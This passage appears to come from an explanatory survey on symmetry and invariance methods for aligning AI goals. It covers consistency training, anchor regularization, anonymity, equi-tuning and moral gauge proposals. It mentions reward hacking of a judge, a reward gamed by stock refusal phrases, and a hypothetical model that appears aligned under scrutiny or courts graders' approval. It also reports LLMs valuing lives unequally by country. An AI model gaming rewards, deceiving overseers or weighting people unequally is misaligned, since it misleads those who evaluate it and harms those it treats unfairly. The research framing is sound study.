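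Others want to use such objectives much more widely. Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues make the case in *Position*, an August 2026 paper on language models that has no connection with the quantum chemistry paper of the same short title. They argue that developers can't detect many faults by scoring one response at a time. An answer that agrees with the user may look reasonable alone, and the fault appears only beside the opposite answer that the model gives to someone with the opposite view. They define a function φ that is 0 when a set of responses is consistent and −1 when it isn't, and propose adding its average to the ordinary training objective:

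maximize: ordinary objective + λ · E[φ]

The paper acknowledges that a model could satisfy φ by giving uselessly cautious answers, and that consistency could make the model too rigid where context should matter. It addresses the first objection by keeping the ordinary objective, which rewards helpfulness, and leaves the second as an open empirical question. Correct cues lost influence, which is evidence that this rigidity is a real drawback.

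### Using a reliable version as an anchor

BCT treats the clean answer as the standard even when it is wrong. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more reliable standard. Developers can often put the same request in several forms. A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice version, but scoring a free-text version usually takes a judge model, which makes mistakes.

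V-REx, the penalty on differences in error between environments, treats all versions alike. Let R_a be the error on the reliable version, called the anchor, and R_o the error on the open-ended one. With two versions, the V-REx objective is

½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

Suppose the anchor's error is 0.1, the open version's error is 0.5, and λ is 5. The table shows what happens if training makes the anchor worse and leaves the open version unchanged.

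| Anchor error | Open error | Average error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Tripling the error on the anchor improves the objective, although the model has become no better at anything. Increasing the anchor error improves the objective whenever λ times the gap is more than 1, and here that product starts at 2.

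Anchor invariance regularization (AIR) changes the penalty:

½(R_a + R_o) + λ(R_o − sg[R_a])²

The term sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means training uses the current value of R_a but treats it as a constant when computing weight updates. Under V-REx, the slope of the objective with respect to R_a starts at ½ − (5/2)·0.4 = −0.5, so training can lower the objective by raising the anchor's error. Under AIR, that slope is +½, which comes entirely from the average error, and the slope with respect to R_o is ½ + 2·5·0.4 = 4.5. The penalty therefore acts only on the open version. But the two versions share the same weights, so a change that helps one could harm the other as a side effect.

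If the model appears to do better on the open version than on the anchor, the penalty lowers its open-version score. Wang and colleagues intend this to protect against reward hacking, since a suspiciously high score may mean the model has learned to exploit the judge. The penalty would also lower the score if the open version really was easier.

They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and maths with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. A group of prompts counted as correct only if the model handled every version in it correctly. These are the results on prompts that the researchers generated in a different way from the training prompts:

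| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% | 23.1% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% | 18.3% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% | 56.5% |

AIR outperformed plain GRPO by an average of 33.49 percentage points on these prompts and 12.71 points on prompts like those in training. V-REx did harm in safety and moral reasoning but not in maths, where a program can check most versions and the gap in reliability is small. This pattern fits the explanation, but the experiment doesn't directly show that V-REx worsened the anchors.

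AIR also helped when the researchers deliberately broke the reward for open versions by giving full marks to any response containing a stock refusal phrase. Models trained with and without AIR both learned to earn this reward, but a stricter judge rated the AIR model's behaviour much safer. The checkable prompts had supplied information that the broken reward lacked.

### The same answer from different goals

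All these experiments measure answers, and models with different goals can give the same answers. Suppose one model aims to be accurate and another aims to say whatever its graders will approve of. If the graders approve of C, both models answer C with and without the cue. By the survival criterion, invariance to the cue can't rule out the second goal, because that goal doesn't depend on the cue either. *Position* raises a similar concern, that a model might become consistent by adopting a coherent but unsafe policy, such as appearing aligned under scrutiny. Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models, but they expect deception to be a coherent fault, the kind that consistency training strengthened in their experiments.

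Exact invariance to every sign of the user's opinion would rule out the goal of agreeing with the user, but real training covers only some of those signs. After BCT, Llama followed the trained cue less but followed the other cues exactly as often as before (42.1%). If Llama had a general tendency to defer to hints, BCT suppressed only one of its triggers. The surviving circuit also suggests that such a tendency remained, although a circuit that carries cues to the answer is not itself a goal. RMCT more than halved Llama's following of the other cues, so the choice of training method can affect how a model responds to cues other than the trained phrase.

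The divisor problems come closest to a test of goal misgeneralization. Consistency training provided no information to distinguish checking the user's answer from confirming it, because its targets came from a model that had already learned to confirm. Training on problems where the user is wrong, with the correct response as the target, would provide that information, as levels with a moved coin did in CoinRun.

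## Which symmetries of a goal can be written down

Before building in a symmetry or training it in, designers have to determine whether a program can apply the transformation exactly to any input, and whether the intended goal stays the same under it. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a program can mirror any image exactly, but some goals depend on left and right. The right answer to a question rarely depends on its wording, but no program can list every rewording.

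| Transformation | Can a program apply it exactly? | A goal that respects it | A goal that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring an image | yes | find the cheese in a maze | obey a road sign |
| Reordering a list | yes | pick the correct answer option | serve people in order of arrival |
| Changing a fact about a person | in structured records | rescue people whatever their nationality | choose a treatment that depends on the patient's age |
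| Paraphrasing | no | answer a factual question | check the wording of a contract |
| Replacing a situation with a morally equivalent one | no | judge a theft the same whatever the thief's name | decide what to ask a victim whose name suggests another language |

Geometric symmetries are easy to write down, because a rotation or reflection moves every pixel to a known place. But designers still have to know which of these symmetries apply to the task. Mirroring a "keep right" sign turns it into a "keep left" sign, so a car that treats mirror images as the same would respond wrongly to one of the signs. *Alignment from equivariance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example involving scale. In satellite photographs taken at the same scale, size distinguishes a real truck from a toy truck on a lawn, and a network that ignores scale might confuse them.

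### People as interchangeable

Welfare economics has an exact version of the idea that everyone counts equally, called anonymity or impartiality. Let u₁ to uₙ be the wellbeing of n people, and let W be the function that says how good the overall outcome is. Anonymity requires

W(u₁, …, uₙ) = W(u_σ(1), …, u_σ(n)) for every reordering σ

This is invariance under the group of all reorderings of the people. If three people have wellbeing 5, 2 and 8, the outcome is exactly as good as one in which they have 8, 5 and 2.

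Anonymity excludes any goal that favours a particular person, but the goals it allows can conflict. For example, three people might have wellbeing levels of 5, 2 and 8 in one outcome and 4 each in another. Maximizing total wellbeing favours the first outcome, by 15 to 12, while maximizing the wellbeing of the worst-off person favours the second, by 4 to 2. Both rules are anonymous, and so is the goal of making everyone as miserable as possible. By the survival criterion, anonymity can therefore rule out a proxy only if the proxy treats people unequally. An assistant that maximized people's reported satisfaction instead of their wellbeing could still satisfy the axiom.

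The anonymity axiom also doesn't require a doctor to ignore a patient's age. Suppose a hospital has one organ, which would give a 20-year-old 50 more years of life or an 80-year-old 5 more. If the two patients swapped their entire medical situations, including their ages, an impartial doctor would give the organ to the other patient. Changing only one patient's age is a different transformation, and it may change how much that patient would benefit. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) lists maximizing benefit, equal treatment and giving priority to the worst off as established principles for such decisions, and cites research showing that people take patients' age into account. The axiom doesn't determine which of these principles is right.

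Testers usually change one attribute that they believe is irrelevant. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulates a disaster in which language models allocate scarce hospital beds. The simulated patients come in pairs with the same clinical severity and story, differing in exactly one demographic attribute. This is possible because a program writes each patient's file. In real notes, changing a patient's nationality would leave a name, first language or travel history that still pointed to the old one.

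### How unequally language models value people

*Utility Engineering* reported the best-known violation of anonymity in language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They fitted a utility to each outcome so that larger differences in utility predicted more consistent choices. For saving N lives in country X, they then fitted the curve

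U_X(N) = a_X · ln N + b_X

If the model valued lives equally, a and b would be the same for every country. If two countries have the same a but different b, N lives in X are worth M lives in Y when N/M = exp((b_Y − b_X)/a). If b_Y exceeds b_X by 2.3a, one life in Y is worth about ten in X. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in China above those in the United States, and lives in Pakistan above both.

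The questions don't include the people's ages or health, so a model could in principle be responding to differences it infers. But length of life can't explain this ranking, because life expectancy is lower in Pakistan than in China or the United States.

A more serious objection is that the format of the question creates the preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on pairs drawn from the same 11 countries, using a scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The model chose "no preference" for every pair when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but a ranking of countries reappeared without it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports something similar for stated preferences more generally. When 24 models were allowed to answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Only "equal preference" agrees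 with anonymity, since "depends" leaves open what the answer depends on.

The forced choices still matter because a system that allocates beds or aid can't always answer "no preference". When forced to choose, an impartial system would choose each side equally often, but GPT-4o didn't.

The measured values also change with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Of six categories of outcomes, the models ranked those about human lives in different regions least consistently. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of seven world regions,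 but it did so for none of them when it had no task. Equality would require an exchange rate of one between regions in every context, so a rate between regions that changes with context must violate anonymity in at least one of them.

*Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (Sainath, 2026) compared how three smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rank 15 groups defined by race, gender or both. All three ranked marginalized groups highest and dominant groups lowest. The ranking was present before instruction tuning, which amplified it several-fold. Adding the separately measured gaps for race and gender overestimated the largest combined gap by 26–40%, so designers who want symmetry across both attributes need to test the combinations.

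Sometimes people disagree about whether the symmetry should hold at all. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much money would make it worth accepting a one-hour delay to an appointment, changing only the user's country. Across the models, the average was $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. For two models, average income explained over 80% of the variation between countries. The researchers consider some variation reasonable, given differences in wages and living costs, and take no position on what would be fair. Anonymity doesn't settle this either, because it applies to wellbeing, and five dollars can add more to a poor person's wellbeing than to a rich person's.

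One model in this study, Mistral Large 3, treated every country alike, but only under one of three wordings of the prompt. Under that wording, it had a value of $25 for all 193 countries. Since $25 was also the highest offer, the model may have refused every offer, which also counts as treating every country alike.

### Equal treatment by construction

Equi-tuning makes a language model treat chosen groups symmetrically without relying on training examples. Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, took the method of averaging a network over transformed inputs and applied it to words. For the groups "man" and "woman", designers write a list of paired words, such as man/woman, he/she and king/queen. The transformation g swaps the words in each pair and leaves neutral words like "doctor" and "chess" alone, so it turns "he is playing chess" into "she is playing chess". Basu and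 colleagues call a model fair if

P(g·X₂ | g·X₁) = P(X₂ | X₁)

where X₁ is the prompt and X₂ the continuation. To achieve this, they run the model on both versions of the prompt and average the probabilities for each next word w:

P_G(w | X) = ½ [ P(w | X) + P(g·w | g·X) ]

Suppose the original model gives "doctor" a probability of 6% after "The man worked as a" and 2% after "The woman worked as a". The averaged model gives it 4% after both. The equality is exact, and it also holds for prompts that nobody tested.

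Basu and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, a small early language model, without further training. They generated 500 continuations per group for each of two kinds of prompt, and used a classifier to label each text as favorable or unfavorable to the group. Averaging reduced the differences in how favorable the texts were to men and women, Black and white people, and gay and straight people, and hardly affected the quality of the text. The small differences that remained came from the classifier, which sometimes scored a sentence differently when only the group's name changed.

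The word lists are hard to get right. English "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so no one-to-one list can always swap it correctly. If "pregnant" counts as neutral, the averaged model must assign the same probability to "the man is pregnant" as to "the woman is pregnant". If the list swaps "Black" and "White", "House" becomes as likely after "the Black" as after "the White". Basu and colleagues acknowledge that sorting a large vocabulary into paired and neutral words is hard. Their relaxed version puts words that don't clearly fit either group into a third category, which is exempt from the symmetry. This version is easier to use, but it no longer guarantees equal probabilities for whole sentences.

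The definition also doesn't specify how the groups should be treated, so a model that insulted both equally would satisfy it. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (Basu, Katdare and colleagues, 2023), therefore adds a second criterion. Its method runs the model on each group's version of the prompt, keeps the output that the classifier scores as most positive, and translates it for the other group. How well the groups are treated then depends on a learned classifier, and the symmetry would not correct that classifier if it mistook flattery for respect.

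### Paraphrase and moral equivalence

Paraphrases don't form a symmetry group as rotations do, because a series of acceptable paraphrases can add up to an unacceptable one. "Within 30 days" can become "within a month", then "in the next few weeks", then "soon", with only a small change in meaning at each step. A model that was exactly invariant to each step would have to treat the first and last phrases alike, even though a tenant could lose a flat over the difference. Designers can therefore only ask for approximate invariance over a limited set of rewordings.

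*Alignment from equivariance* suggests going further by building moral principles into networks as equivariances. The post presents each principle as a commuting diagram, a square with two routes from one corner to the opposite one. In one example, the first route is to change the name in a report of embezzlement and then ask the model what to do. The second is to ask the model first and then change the name in its answer. The diagram commutes if both routes give the same result, as equivariance requires. The author hopes that one correction from a human would then carry over to all equivalent cases, much as an equivariant image network learns from fewer pictures.

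The post also gives a case where the principle is doubtful. The same law should apply whether the victim of an assault is called Ahmed or Colin, but the author thinks one could argue for asking the two men different questions. For example, a name may suggest that the victim would prefer to speak another language, though this is weak evidence, since many people called Ahmed speak only English. A model that had to ignore names would lose that evidence, just as language models lost the benefit of correct cues after consistency training.

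The author admits having no mechanism for making a network equivariant to a moral principle, and proposes starting with a toy language model that produces two-word sentences. In the comments, a researcher who builds equivariant networks offers to design one for any specific group. The engineering is feasible once the group is specified, but nobody has written down the group of morally irrelevant changes.

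The author also hopes that the mathematics for combining rotations with shifts could help when moral principles conflict, but these are different problems. A network that respects both rotations and shifts also respects every combination of them. When keeping a promise would hurt someone, two principles support different actions in the same situation, and no transformation is involved.

*Moral gauge theory*, another speculative forum post, borrows a kind of symmetry from physics. A gauge is a convention that affects the numbers but nothing observable, such as which point in a circuit counts as zero volts. Moving the zero might change the readings at two points from 3 and 12 volts to 103 and 112, but the difference is still 9. The post treats moral frameworks as such conventions. It proposes a reward that depends only on quantities that are the same in every framework, in the hope that it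 would still work in unfamiliar situations.

The author answers five objections:

| Objection | Author's reply |
|---|---|
| The proposal claims to be a universal moral theory. | It doesn't even specify the symmetry group. It claims only that the mathematics of rewards allows such symmetries. |
| Moral frameworks may differ too much for anything to stay the same across them. | Then no reward built on them will generalize reliably, and designers should discard any reward that lacks the invariance. |
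| Nobody can know which symmetries are correct. | True, since morality supplies no measurable feedback, but some are plausible, such as similar judgements for statements with similar meanings. |
| It is unclear how to implement this. | The author isn't sure, and suggests a training penalty like the one in invariant risk minimization. |
| The reward may still be a proxy. | Proxies may turn out to lack the invariance, which would expose them. The author hasn't thought this through. |

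The last reply is the most relevant to goal misgeneralization, but it fails for proxies that share the symmetry, such as CoinRun's end wall under mirroring. The second reply obscures a deeper problem. Let r(x; m) be the reward that action x earns under moral framework m. The proposal requires r(x; m) = r(x; m′) for any two frameworks. Any reward that ignores m meets this requirement, including one given only for long answers. To exclude such rewards, designers would have to base r on which actions each framework recommends. But if one framework recommends a lie and another forbids it, no single reward can match both. Changing the moral framework can therefore change what should be done, whereas changing the voltage convention never changes whether the lamp will light.

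A commenter raised a related criticism of an earlier gauge theory in economics. As the author summarizes it, the theory depends on an arbitrary choice of how to translate between viewpoints. The author agrees that this choice is hard but considers the difficulty useful, because failure to find an invariant would be a warning about the reward. That test would work only if someone first specified the translation.

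### When the training data are silent

Even when a program can apply a transformation exactly, the training data may not show whether the goal is invariant to it. In *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) propose that designers list the symmetries that might hold and require the network to have each one unless the training data contradict it.

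The justification comes from how people collect data. Most photographs in a dataset are upright because the people who assembled it looked for variety in the features they thought would matter, such as the breed of dog, and not in orientation. Mouli and Ribeiro therefore count the lack of variation as evidence that orientation doesn't affect the label. An ordinary network doesn't have this assumption built in, so training doesn't determine how it classifies sideways pictures.

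To apply the rule, they split each neuron's weights into parts that respect more or fewer of the listed symmetries. Take an image with two pixels, a and b, and a mirror flip that exchanges them. The weights (3, 1) split into 2·(1, 1) and 1·(1, −1). The first part responds to a + b, which the flip doesn't change, and the second to a − b, which changes sign. Training then minimizes

error + λ · R

where the penalty R is larger when the network uses the less symmetric parts. The second part survives only if the network needs it to fit the data. Mouli and Ribeiro choose the largest λ that keeps accuracy on held-out training data within 5% of the best.

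The researchers tested the method on 12 tasks with images of digits and sequences of numbers. The method learned the invariances that the training data did not contradict. Ordinary networks failed on new data when some transformation was irrelevant, and networks with every listed invariance built in failed when some transformation mattered. But the researchers generated the training data to fit their assumption, so the tests don't show how often real datasets fit it.

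The rule works for digits. If the training set contains both 6s and 9s, invariance to half-turns would raise the error, so the network drops it. In the maze with cheese at the top right, no training example contradicts quarter-turn symmetry, so the network would adopt it and could not learn "go to the top right".

The same default can produce the wrong symmetry. Suppose a training set of road signs includes "keep right" but not "keep left". Nothing in the set contradicts mirror invariance, so the network will read the first "keep left" sign it meets as "keep right". The agent trained to reach a yellow line is a harder case. Every object in its mazes is a yellow line, so the data contradict neither invariance to colour nor invariance to shape. If the designers list both, the agent should end up ignoring both features and going to whatever object it finds. When the data don't rule out a listed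 symmetry, the rule favours the least specific goal that earns full reward. The designers can avoid this only by leaving one of the symmetries off the list, and to do that they have to know which goal they want.

In a later paper, *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-Invariant Classification in OOD Tasks*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2022) search instead for the symmetries a classifier must break to predict correctly in both training and test. The candidate symmetries no longer have to be rearrangements of pixels. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of treating pendulum swings as equivalent if they differ only in their initial potential energy. Designers still have to supply the candidates.

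### Form and meaning

Most symmetries that a program can apply exactly concern form, such as orientation, order or the choice between paired words, but proxy goals often differ from the intended goal in meaning. Among the proxies that researchers have found or induced, exact symmetries can exclude "go to the top right", "move right" and "choose option A", which all refer to a position or direction. They can't exclude "go to the end wall", "collect every key", "follow the partner" or "confirm the user's answer". Rotating a maze doesn't change which objects are keys, and reordering the options doesn't change which answer the user believes.

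The anonymity axiom is a partial exception. It is exact, and it concerns what matters morally, not just how a situation looks. But it is exact because it takes each person's wellbeing as a given number. A language model has to work out from a description who the people are and how they would fare. The axiom doesn't constrain that step, so a proxy for wellbeing could enter there.

Which symmetries designers can write down also depends on how the system stores its input. No fixed rearrangement of pixels moves the coin in every CoinRun level and leaves the rest alone. But the program that generates the levels stores the coin's position as a pair of numbers, which are easy to change. A triage simulator can likewise change a patient's nationality by editing one field. Designers can therefore write down more symmetries for simulated worlds and structured records than for photographs or conversations.

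A transformation that separates a proxy from the goal also produces training examples that separate them, which limits the benefit of building in the symmetry. Anyone who can move the coin exactly can train on the resulting levels, and a symmetric network adds only its guarantee for situations outside the training set. For a language model that might be aiming for its graders' approval instead of the truth, the corresponding transformation would change what the graders believe and keep the facts fixed. Designers can do this for arithmetic by planting errors in the answer key. But if they don't know the answer to a question, they can't tell whether they have changed the graders' beliefs or the facts.
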